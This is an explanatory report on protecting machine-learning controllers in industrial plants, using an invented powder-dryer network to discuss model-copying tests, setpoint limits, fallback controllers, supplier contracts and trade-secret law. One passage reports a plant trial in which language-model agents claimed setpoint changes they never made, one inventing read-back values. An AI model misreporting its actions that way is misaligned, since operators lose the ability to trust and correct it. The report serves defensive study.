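Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Six organisations said model stealing was the attack that would hurt them most, and ten said data poisoning was. Some expected their cloud provider to handle security. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, so firms elsewhere may have been even less prepared.

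Three years later, testing still seemed rare. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*. Almost none had tested a model against attack before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks. Machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other. That would be a problem at the dryer, where the supplier's data scientists know how the network works but the plant's security staff know who can get into the database. The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing website, so the sample may not resemble the staff of an industrial supplier.

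One reason for the neglect may be that practitioners seldom hear of thefts. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 17.3% said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five of their descriptions matched a known attack on machine learning, and none of these involved copying. Thirteen practitioners considered model stealing irrelevant because of how they used their model. One of them argued that using it required domain knowledge. This would do little to protect the dryer's supplier, because a competitor with a similar dryer has that knowledge.

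In a later survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their AI systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). In 35.3% of cases, outsiders could send queries and see the answers, which is the access most published copying attacks require. The table compares how many queries outsiders could send with the number used in 40 papers on model stealing.

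| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Papers using this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Researchers have therefore concentrated on a middle range that few practitioners offer. In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but not choose its inputs, much like someone who has stolen the dryer's log. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied copying under these conditions. They also grouped clients with employees rather than outsiders, so their figures don't cover copying by a customer such as the dryer's owner.

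More recent evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models. A machine-learning background made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

Firms can also buy help from companies that sell AI security services. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 50 of these companies. The most common service was penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a system. A penetration test can show whether an intruder can reach the dryer's model file, but it doesn't normally measure how much of the log someone would need in order to copy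 the network. About half of the companies said that clients who thought their existing security was enough, or who underestimated the risk, showed little interest.

These companies have a commercial reason to call their clients complacent, but businesses' own answers partly support them. In DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024), 47% of businesses had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks, according to Stedman of IFF Research, which ran the survey. None of these studies focused on industrial control.

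### Before the test

An assessment should start by stating what must stay secret and from whom. A requirement such as "the model must stay confidential" is too vague to test. The dryer's supplier might instead write that a competitor who subscribes to its service must not obtain a controller that dries powder as well as the supplier's. The plant might write that the supplier's other customers must not learn its recipe.

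The firm then lists every place where someone could reach the model's inputs, outputs, files or hardware. The cloud interface and the plant's database are obvious, but firms may forget database backups, spreadsheets that staff export for monthly reports, demonstration accounts for prospective customers, and the laptop that a maintenance engineer uses to install updates. Zhao and colleagues add that attackers can exploit interfaces that accept batches of queries, and can combine information from service tiers that return different levels of detail. For each access point, the list should record who can use it, whether they can choose the readings sent to the model, how precise the answers are, and whether anyone would notice misuse.

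This list sometimes makes a copying experiment unnecessary. If the model file sits unencrypted on the plant's server, the firm should fix that first.

Next, the firm decides which failure to test for. A competitor needs only an approximate copy to undercut the firm, so the firm should measure how well a copy runs the dryer. If it fears that someone will calculate which memory bits to flip, it should test whether an attacker can obtain the original parameters. If it fears that the model will reveal the recipe, it needs the membership and property inference tests used in privacy research. A firm that tests only for exact recovery may underestimate its risk, because in Qaiss and colleagues' simulations of power analysis, an approximate copy took far fewer traces than an exact one.

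Finally, the firm estimates the queries, equipment and skilled labour an attacker would need for each route, and the attacker's risk of discovery. The firm should first test the route that is easiest for an attacker, even if another is more technically interesting.

### Designing the test

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a few explicitly described the attacker they had in mind. This makes results hard to compare, since an attacker with the original training data has a much easier task than one with random inputs. They recommend that testers state five things in advance:

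- **Data.** At the dryer, the attacker might have the plant's own log, readings from a similar dryer elsewhere, or no real readings at all.
- **Outputs.** The attacker might see exact setpoints, rounded setpoints, or setpoints with explanations.
- **Design.** The attacker might know that the network has 32 hidden units, or have to guess.
- **Head start.** The attacker might begin with a model that somebody has already trained for another dryer.
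- **Query budget.** This should include queries used to choose between finished copies. A tester who trains on 10,000 answers and uses another 2,000 to pick the best copy has spent 12,000.

It makes sense to run the copying test under both generous and realistic assumptions about what an outsider has, because generous assumptions show the worst case and realistic ones are a better guide to everyday risk. The testers should also check that the data they assume an outsider could get doesn't overlap with the original model's training records.

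Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting a copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the original model's accuracy. A copy that keeps 95% of batches within the moisture limits is less impressive if the original keeps 99%.

The testers need written permission from the owners of the model and the data. They should query a separate instance of the service that is not connected to the burner, because strange readings could otherwise send it dangerous setpoints. Oliynyk and colleagues also note that live services change over time and hide details the testers need. The test instance should still have the same rounding and query limits as the live one, or the results will be of little use in judging the service that customers use.

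### A worked test on the dryer

The dryer's log records 8,640 input-output pairs a day, or about 3.15 million a year. To find out how much of this data a thief would need to copy the model, the testers train copies on increasingly large shares of the log and measure each copy's error on periods left out of its training.

Testers should set aside whole weeks of data for testing rather than random rows. A random split would put a near-identical neighbour of almost every test reading in the training data, making the copy look better than it is. Setting aside one week from each month of a year's data leaves 281 days for training. Within the held-out weeks, the testers score ordinary running separately from cold starts and sensor faults.

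A firm might train five copies on each share of the training data, with different starting weights, and keep the best. It should use part of the training data to choose the best copy and save the held-out weeks for the final score. It should also compare the copy's error with a baseline, such as always guessing the average setpoint. If the setpoints follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five degrees, that guess will be off by about four degrees on average.

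All the other errors in this table are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Training data | Pairs | Average error in ordinary running | Average error in cold starts and sensor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average) | 0 | 4.0° | 9.0° |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 3.1° | 8.8° |
| 7 days in a row | 60,480 | 2.0° | 8.5° |
| 30 days in a row | 259,200 | 1.3° | 7.6° |
| 30 days spread over the year | 259,200 | 0.4° | 5.9° |
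| All 281 days | 2,427,840 | 0.2° | 5.1° |

One day's log contains about 19 pairs for each of the network's 449 parameters, yet in this example the copy is only slightly better than guessing because the pairs cover one day's weather and one delivery of powder. Thirty scattered days are far more useful than thirty in a row, even though the number of pairs is the same. A supplier's limit on how many rows anyone could download would therefore do little to stop a thief who could choose the dates.

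The testers can plot the copy's error against the number of days of records used. If the error levels off well above zero, more ordinary records probably won't help, and the copier needs records from different conditions or a better method. Here the copy is good enough for routine production but would mislead a saboteur planning for a cold start. An intruder with the plant's cloud login could choose the readings and might do much better, so the testers need to test that case separately on the separate instance. The earlier estimate of 10,000 queries for exact recovery is a reasonable number to start with, and the service's normal rounding should be switched on.

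Average error can hide dangerous mistakes. A copy that gets 99 setpoints exactly right and the next one wrong by 20 degrees has an average error of only 0.2 degrees. Testers should therefore also report how often the copy is off by more than, say, two degrees, and how long each of those errors lasts.

A recorded log also can't show whether the copy's small errors would cancel out or build up once it ran the dryer. Anyone who plans to use the copy as a backup should test it first on a simulated dryer and then in advisory use.

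Finally, a firm can compare the cost of copying a controller with the cost of building one from scratch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that copying takes three weeks of an engineer's time at $2,500 a week and $100 of computing, a total of $7,600. Building takes 26 weeks of the same engineer's time ($65,000) and 40 trial batches at $1,500 each ($60,000), a total of $125,000. Copying then costs about 6% as much as building.

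Trial batches account for nearly half the cost of building a new controller. The log covers only the temperatures the network set, so a builder has to try others to find out whether they work better. Someone copying the network can skip these trials because its setpoints already reflect what the supplier learned. The comparison leaves out the legal risk of copying and the chance that a new controller would be better than the original.

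### Why the supplier and the plant may want different answers

Before the test, the firm should set the maximum error at which a copy counts as successful, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the result. The threshold should be based on how much error the process can tolerate. If powder stays within its moisture limits when the temperature is half a degree off, a copy with errors below half a degree is as useful as the original.

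The supplier might require that any copy trained on 30 days of records have an average error of at least one degree. The network in the table meets this requirement if the days are consecutive (1.3 degrees) but not if they are scattered (0.4 degrees), so the supplier must also specify which days the copier gets.

The plant may want the model to be copyable, because a copy could serve as its backup. It might require an average error below half a degree during normal operation, which the copy trained on all 281 days achieves. The supplier could respond to the same result by making its setpoints coarser, which would worsen both the plant's backup and any thief's copy.

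A supplier that wants to advertise a secure model may be tempted to test it against a weak attacker. The plant should therefore ask which version the supplier tested, what data and how many queries the testers had, and how large the copy's errors were. It should also ask about leaks of training data, because a model that is hard to copy can still reveal a customer's recipe.

<br>

A plant can run several checks without seeing inside the model. If its contract and the law allow, it can run the log test itself. It can check whether the model file on its server is readable, and whether the service returns explanations or more decimal places than the burner needs. It can also keep a fixed set of readings, send them to a separate instance after every update and compare the setpoints with the previous ones. A difference would show that the model had changed, but a changed model could also return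 the same setpoints for those readings.

The plant can't learn from its own queries who else has access to a model trained on its data, or how well the supplier protects its backups. It has to rely on what the supplier says or on an outside inspection. Kumar and colleagues suggested adapting the "transparency centres" where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors examine source code at a secure site. An engineer at such a centre could examine all 449 of the dryer network's parameters without taking a copy. The plant would still need proof that the inspected network was the one sending its setpoints.

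### Catalogues and testing tools

Kumar and colleagues also called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, now maintains a catalogue for AI systems called ATLAS, which groups techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies. In an assessment, ATLAS is mainly useful as a checklist. A team that has listed the cloud interface and the database might realise from it that they have forgotten the supplier's software updates.

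NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines common terms. For example, a reader who sees "gray-box" in a test report can ask what the tester knew in advance. A firm cannot learn from either document how many queries it would take to copy its own model. A catalogue entry shows that a technique exists, but whether it would work on the dryer depends on the dryer's sensors, rounding and access controls.

Open-source tools save testers from programming known attacks themselves. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues mentioned the tools CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and hoped that researchers would extend such testing to model stealing and inversion. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now includes extraction attacks, but they are written for classifiers, so a tester would have to adapt them to a network that outputs a temperature. Ordinary model-fitting software is enough for the log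 test.

A standard tool also lets another team repeat the test, which makes it a good starting point. But its attacks are general-purpose, and a skilled attacker would tailor the method to the dryer, so the firm should treat the tool's result as the least an attacker could achieve.

### When the attempt to copy fails

A successful copy proves that copying is possible under the stated conditions, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is impossible, because another tester might succeed with better data, a larger budget or a cleverer method. In the invented example, a tester who had data from only 30 consecutive days would have reported an error of 1.3 degrees and never learned that data from scattered days reduced the error to 0.4 degrees. Mathematics can't yet fill this gap in general, as Zhao and colleagues write that current theory is insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits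 of extraction.

Testers who fail to copy a network could check their method by building a practice network of the same size with known parameters, feeding it the plant's recorded readings and trying to copy it from its unrounded setpoints. If they can't copy that either, the problem probably lies in their method or data, and their first failure is little evidence that the real network can't be copied. If they succeed, the first failure is stronger evidence, though it still doesn't prove it. They should record failed attempts in enough detail for a later team to try something different.

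The test result also goes out of date. The firm should repeat the test when the supplier updates the model, adds decimal places or explanations to the output, or gives another contractor access to the database, and when researchers publish a much better attack.

Updating the model also affects the log. If a new version runs the dryer two degrees cooler, a copy trained equally on setpoints from both versions will tend to average the two and be about one degree off from each. Frequent updates may therefore hinder a thief who doesn't know when they happened. They will also make the plant's own backup inaccurate unless the plant records the model's version number with every setpoint.

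## Engineering safeguards: limits, separation and fallback

An attack is still possible even if an attempt to copy the model has failed or the model's signature is valid, so engineers try to design plants that stay safe if someone copies or alters the model, or if its output is wrong or stops. These safeguards can't rely on secrecy. An intruder with an exact copy of the dryer network can work out which false readings would produce a particular setpoint, but a temperature limit holds even if the intruder knows about it.

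### The agencies' advice

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that plants push data out of the OT network to AI systems rather than give those systems standing access to it. It also recommends one-way transfers where data has to pass to the business network. An intruder who takes over the supplier's cloud would then have access to the plant's readings but no route to its PLCs.

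This works better for a model that predicts maintenance than for the dryer network, whose setpoints have to be sent back into the plant. The plant could run the network on its own server. Alternatively, a program inside the plant could connect to the supplier every ten seconds, fetch a single number and disconnect. The number might still be wrong, but an intruder at the supplier would find it much harder to explore the plant.

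The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. Where a model does update the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to trigger human intervention. Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity clearly distinct from those of human users and other machines. For the dryer, a year of readings and setpoints would take only about 200 megabytes. Someone could train a copy of the model from this log alone, so the plant has to control who can read it.

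Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, then move to realistic systems with real control hardware, and only after that to the live plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a learned controller is ready. A program simulates the controller under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the point where it starts to fail. The program then approves the controller, rejects it or makes no decision, in which case a conventional controller stays in use.

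In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the program reached a decision on 88.6% of controllers. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. An error rate of 4.4% is too high for a plant to drop its other safeguards. The result also applies only to the simulated conditions and the version tested, so it doesn't cover a model that someone alters afterwards.

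The guidance is firmest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible but false information. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) adds that a model that receives only the text of a command may lack the information it needs. For example, setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute may be safe when its light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, but unsafe when someone has broken the beam.

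In one test, four language models judged 15 commands, each of which was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. Without the state, none of the models could reliably tell the two cases apart. With the state and the safety rules, the best model got both answers right for 13 of the commands and the worst for none. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, and a bigger one might do better. But no model can work out the state of a light curtain from a command worded the same in both cases. A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 right. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same rules supplied the expected answers, but it shows that the check doesn't need a language model.

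### One command from model to valve

Suppose the plant runs the dryer network on its own server and puts a small gateway computer between the server and the PLC. The gateway performs the checks, and neither the supplier nor the server can reprogram it. If the checks ran on the same server as the network, an intruder who altered one could alter the other.

The server verifies the supplier's digital signature when it loads the network and goes back to the previous version if the check fails. A memory fault can still change the weights later, so the gateway could repeat the plant's fixed test readings every hour, not just after updates. With a cloud service, the plant has no file to verify, so it depends on the later checks.

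The gateway rejects any of the twelve readings that are missing, out of date or physically impossible before they reach the network. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the chilled-water valves in two hotels, whose forecasting model replaces a missing reading with the sensor's usual value for that time of day. That is reasonable for a forecast, but controlling a dryer with substituted values is riskier, so the gateway should stop using the network after a few missing readings.

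The network then returns a setpoint. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption*, an intruder who controlled this path could push the setpoint beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or change it faster than the process can absorb. Michael Hoffman of SANS recommends checking values against equipment limits, capping how fast they can change, flagging any outside the normal operating range, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

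A cap on the rate of change needs an earlier value to measure from. Ali and colleagues measure each change from the last command the valve carried out, whoever issued it, and allow at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a closed valve needs ten steps to open fully. If the cap compared each setpoint only with the model's previous one, the dryer network could gradually raise its setpoint to 90 °C while an operator held the dryer at 75 °C, then cause a sudden jump when the operator handed back control. The hotel system has so far only logged its advice without moving any valves, so its limits are sensible but have not yet been tested in use.

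After the PLC applies the setpoint, the gateway checks the result against an independent sensor's reading. A second humidity sensor with its own wiring can expose a false signal from the first. An instrument that measures the moisture of the finished powder is better, because it can reveal a bad result whatever the cause. Even untampered sensors sometimes disagree, so the plant has to allow some tolerance, and an attacker can avoid detection by staying within it.

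Finally, the network must not be able to change the limit at which the safety instrumented system shuts the burner down. In *PLCBench* (2026), AI agents attacked real PLC software connected to simulated plants. They read valid data in 142 runs and also wrote to the PLC in 141 of those. The researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable, so the figure doesn't show how common the weakness is. They advise that, where the consequences justify it, safety mechanisms should not rely on data that a user can change through the same interface.

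### A live trial of command checks

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a similar chain of checks on a working plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Language-model agents had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it, and could change only one setpoint per run. Fixed software compared every command with a list of permitted setpoints, a permitted range, a maximum step, and hourly and cumulative limits on change. It also checked whether a person had recently changed anything. If the command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back to confirm.

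Over 14 runs, the software received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of these named the wrong setpoint, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the maximum step. The agents still reached their target in 12 runs. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the refusal rate overstates how reckless the agents were. Nobody tried to defeat the checks, so the trial is good evidence that they catch mistakes but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker.

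In at least four runs, the agents also reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values that it claimed to have read back from the plant. An operator who supervised it through its messages would have thought it was working normally. Anyone who approves an agent's actions therefore needs to see readings directly from the plant.

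### What a hostile model can still do

Suppose the dryer normally runs at 80 °C, and the gateway accepts setpoints from 60 to 95 °C and lets them change by at most 0.5 °C a minute. (Earlier examples used temperatures around 110 °C to keep the arithmetic simple.) Starting from 80 °C, the most that a hostile network can raise the setpoint in t minutes is

the smaller of 0.5 × t and 15

The model can raise the setpoint by at most 5 °C every ten minutes, up to a limit of 95 °C, so going from 80 °C to the limit takes at least half an hour. An intruder who used false readings to trigger a hidden 30-degree increase would have to keep them up for that half hour to gain 15 degrees, which gives the operators a chance to notice.

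The gateway should trim an excessive change to the cap instead of rejecting it. With six setpoints a minute, the cap allows each one to move by only about 0.08 °C. If the network correctly output a setpoint 3 °C higher and the gateway rejected every change above the cap, the setpoint would never move. With trimming, the setpoint would rise by the full 3 °C in six minutes.

A hostile network can still do expensive damage within these limits. It could lower the setpoint by 2 °C, which takes four minutes and looks like an ordinary adjustment. If the line makes 500 kilograms of powder an hour and the laboratory tests a sample every four hours, the plant could make two tonnes of damp powder before anyone knew. Powder that was only slightly too damp might pass the test and spoil in a customer's warehouse. The network could also raise the setpoint by 5 °C and lower it again every 20 minutes, which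 would make the product uneven and wear out the burner's valve. A daily limit on total movement would stop the swings but not the steady 2 °C error. The plant would need to measure the powder's moisture more often to catch the error.

Tighter limits would reduce the possible harm but also make the model less useful. A range of 78 to 82 °C would prevent the network from responding properly to a very wet delivery. Joo and Kim ran into this problem when they asked the agents to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C. The cumulative limit let the agents change the supply-air setpoint by only 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C.

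A rate cap can also delay a necessary correction. If the powder feed stops, there is less water to evaporate and the dryer may overheat within minutes, but a 10 °C cut in the setpoint would take 20 minutes under the cap. The PLC's ordinary logic should respond to a stopped feed without waiting for the network.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The range and rate limits apply to the setpoint regardless of the dryer's state. Runtime assurance also monitors the state of the process. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the process until a monitor detects that the process is too close to a safety boundary. The monitor then switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority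 so that engineers don't have to verify it completely.

The boundary has to lie where the simple controller can still recover. For the dryer, engineers might calculate the index

(T − 80)² / 15² + r² / 2²

where T is the air temperature in °C and r is how fast it is changing in degrees a minute. The 15 and the 2 are invented here, but in practice they would come from tests of the simple controller. It takes over when the index reaches 1. At a steady 92 °C, the index is 0.64 and the neural network stays in charge. If the air is at 92 °C and warming by 1.4 °C a minute, the index is 1.13, so the simple controller takes over before the dryer gets too hot to recover in time.

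Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a similar index to keep a pendulum balanced upright. After a hard push, the neural network was destabilizing the pendulum, so the monitor switched to the simple controller, which stabilized it. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented control from constantly switching between the two.

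Their second trial used a wheeled rover in a corridor. The monitor and the safe controller ran in an isolated part of the computer with no internet access and used a laser scanner to measure distances. As the rover approached a wall, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's output, so that it could command up to 2 metres a second. The safe controller slowed the rover in several places, and it finished the course without an emergency stop. In another run, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safe controller issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

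These trials on real hardware are good evidence that a simple controller can contain a faulty network. But the simulated attack was easy to detect, because a speed limit is designed to catch excessive speed. The researchers didn't try anything like holding the dryer 2 °C too cool, nor did they falsify the laser scanner's readings, which both controllers used.

The method has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let the learned controller operate only where engineers can certify that the backup could recover. If engineers estimate the dryer's recoverable range too cautiously, the simple controller will take over too often and the plant will lose some of the network's savings. An alternative is a safety filter, which passes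 safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), it never does in the traditional design. At the dryer, a single false alarm would then disable the network permanently. If control always returned automatically, a tampered network could cause trouble repeatedly. One compromise is to allow one automatic return a day and require a person's approval after that.

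The safeguard can also fail, or human supervisors can turn it off, as with the filter in the aircraft design that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines. A plant should therefore raise an alarm whenever its safeguard is off and log who turned it off.

### Is network separation enough?

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control, has plants group equipment into zones and allow traffic between zones only through defined connections called conduits. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants following the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasoned that the network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the plant allows it. A marketing manager at Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, likewise said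 that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

Past intrusions offer some support for this view. SANS reports that the same intrusions were slower, easier to detect and easier to manage in plants with a defensible architecture. Ejona Preçi, the security chief at the manufacturer Lindal Group, also treats separation as one of the basics. But in Help Net Security's *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking*, she argues that AI gives plants more to protect, including data pipelines and model outputs. An attacker who poisons the data might hide early signs of equipment trouble.

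Reynolds's argument is convincing for an AI feature that doesn't need to communicate outside its zone. The dryer network, however, has to send setpoints to the PLC, so the plant must allow that traffic. Network equipment can confirm that the right server sent a setpoint, but not that the temperature is right for the powder. The table compares the safeguards for the dryer.

| What goes wrong | Network separation | Range and rate limits | Independent sensor |
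|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder in the office network tries to reach the PLC | Blocks the attempt if no permitted route exists | No help if the intruder bypasses the gateway | May reveal the effect |
| A signed update contains a poisoned model | No help, because the update uses a permitted route | Limit the size and speed of the error | May reveal a slow shift |
| Someone tampers with the humidity sensor | No help against tampering at the sensor itself | Limit the size and speed of the error | Reveals it if the second sensor is sound |
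| The process drifts away from the training data | No help | Limit the size of the error | May reveal it |
| The supplier's cloud stops answering | No help | No setpoint to check | No help, so a fallback has to take over |

For a model that can only read data, separation may remove most of the direct physical risk, although operators can still act on bad advice. A closed-loop model needs the other safeguards too. Separation should usually come first, because an intruder who can write directly to the PLC can bypass every check in the gateway.

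### Human approval and fallback

Instead of approving every setpoint, an operator could approve one temperature each hour and let the network vary it by up to 2 °C. That would cut approvals in an eight-hour shift from 2,880 to eight, and a hostile network could move no more than 2 °C from the approved temperature. The drawback is that if a very wet delivery arrives just after an approval, the network can't respond fully until the next one, and the powder will be too damp in the meantime.

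CISA and its partners advise plants to set thresholds in advance for when to stop using the AI, and to build in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. If setpoints stop arriving, the dryer's PLC might hold the last one for two minutes and then move gradually to a fixed temperature for that product. A conventional controller could then adjust the temperature based on exhaust humidity. This fallback has to run inside the plant. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) covers seven years of climate control at more than 30 indoor growing facilities, and reports that sites without internet for hours or days kept running normally because their control logic was local. Facilities that tried to go straight to autonomous control had more manual overrides, which is a reason to start with an advisory stage, as at Yokkaichi.

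A copy of the network could replace the supplier's service if the supplier went bankrupt, but it would be a poor fallback if someone had tampered with the original, because it may reproduce the original's errors. The conventional controller avoids this problem if engineers design it without using the network's outputs.

The fallback may also have to run for weeks. SANS found that nearly one in five industrial security incidents took more than a month to fix, but few practitioners in its general survey were confident they could operate safely by hand for more than 48 hours. A fixed temperature that keeps the dryer safe but produces unsaleable powder would be of little use during an incident that long.

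The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel. Operators also need to practise running the equipment by hand. One eight-hour shift a month would take up about 1% of the dryer's running time. If operators wasted an extra 5% of the powder during that shift, the plant would lose 200 kilograms a month, a tenth of what it could lose in four hours of undetected tampering. Some practice shifts should include a cold start, because operators who take over only when the dryer is running steadily will learn little about handling a disturbance.

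## Contracts, standards and law

A plant can build its own limits and fallback, but it needs the supplier's agreement to inspect the model, retain an old version or keep using it after the supplier has gone. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

### What to ask a supplier for

CISA and its partners list six things plant owners should demand from OT vendors. The table's right-hand column applies them to the dryer.

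| Demand | What the dryer's contract could require |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features | The supplier states that a neural network sets the temperature and can write to the PLC |
| A software bill of materials (a list of components) and the model's supply chain | The supplier names its software libraries, where the network runs and any other company that receives the readings |
| Notice of unsafe behaviour | The supplier reports any sign that the network can output a bad setpoint, even if another customer found it |
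| Limits on the use of plant data | The supplier doesn't train on the readings without consent, and states where and how it stores them |
| Operation without a constant connection | The network runs on the plant's own server |
| Power to switch AI features off | Operators can return to conventional control without asking the supplier |

A bill of materials may reveal little about the model. The agencies note that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so a list could name every library but omit the model's version. The plant should also ask for a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for model components they make available to others.

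The six demands don't include notice of model changes. The dryer's contract could require 30 days' notice and a two-week trial in which the new version runs alongside the old one without controlling the burner. The trial would produce 120,960 pairs of setpoints to compare. The plant should also be able to freeze its current version for, say, two years. The freeze should cover the network's parameters but not the software around them, which may need security fixes.

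A contract needs exit terms because suppliers fail, retire products and suspend services. The notice period should be at least as long as the plant needs to find a replacement. In the invented cost comparison, building a new controller took 26 weeks, so 90 days' notice would leave the plant without one for about three months. Deleting the plant's data when the contract ends doesn't remove what the model has learned from it, so the contract should also state whether the supplier may keep selling that model.

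### Escrow and audits

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt, ends support or fails to restore the service within an agreed time. Along with the 449 parameters, the deposit has to include instructions for retraining and the code that converts the readings, since a moisture of 12% may have to be entered as 0.12, for example. The supplier must also deposit each new version. The escrow agent can check a deposit by running the model on recorded readings and comparing the setpoints with those in the plant's log.

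The plant needs a licence to use and modify the released copy, or it may be unable to retrain the network when the process drifts. In the US, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep its rights to licensed trade secrets and software if a bankrupt supplier's estate rejects the licence. Insolvency law differs between European countries, so a plant there needs local legal advice.

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the model from. The supplier can reduce this risk by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key among three parties so that any two can recover it. For example, if the key is 7, the supplier can hide it in the line y = 7 + 3x. The escrow agent receives the point (1, 10), the plant receives (2, 13) and the supplier's lawyer receives (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.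 Real systems use far larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. If the supplier disappears, the agent and the plant can open the deposit together. They could also do so dishonestly, so the contract needs a penalty for early release.

Audits create a similar problem. CISA and its partners advise plants to include audit capabilities, access controls and incident response in cloud contracts, and ETSI recommends independent security testers. But testers allowed to send 10,000 queries of their choice could probably recover the dryer network, and their results would then be as sensitive as the model. The supplier can have named testers work on its premises, report only error figures and delete any copies they make. The contract must also exempt these tests from any ban on reverse engineering, or the plant could breach the contract by checking whether the model is easy to copy.

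A supplier can offer a cheaper kind of escrow by letting the plant train a backup model on its own log and use that model only if the service stops. The supplier gives up little, since the plant already has the data.

### When copying a model is lawful

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The dryer network's parameters could qualify, but the supplier's claim would be weaker if it left the file unencrypted on customers' servers without binding the customers to confidentiality. The act prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, but does not count reverse engineering as improper. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court had already described reverse engineering as a fair way to discover a trade secret.

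A competitor that buys a device and measures its power use has a reasonable defence, but an intruder who measures a stolen device does not. Breaking the device's encryption is riskier, even for a buyer, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 separately restricts bypassing locks on copyrighted works.

It is less clear whether mass querying counts as fair discovery. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. A supplier could make the same argument about thousands of queries to its model, but the case concerned a database, not a trained model.

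The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to. This fits a purchased device well, but a cloud customer never possesses the model, and it is unsettled whether a service open to any subscriber is "available to the public".

<br>

A contract can remove much of this freedom. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a different appeals court had refused to enforce a similar ban because it rested on a state law that conflicted with federal copyright law. US courts also differ on whether breaking such a clause counts as trade secret theft, which carries heavier penalties than breach of contract.

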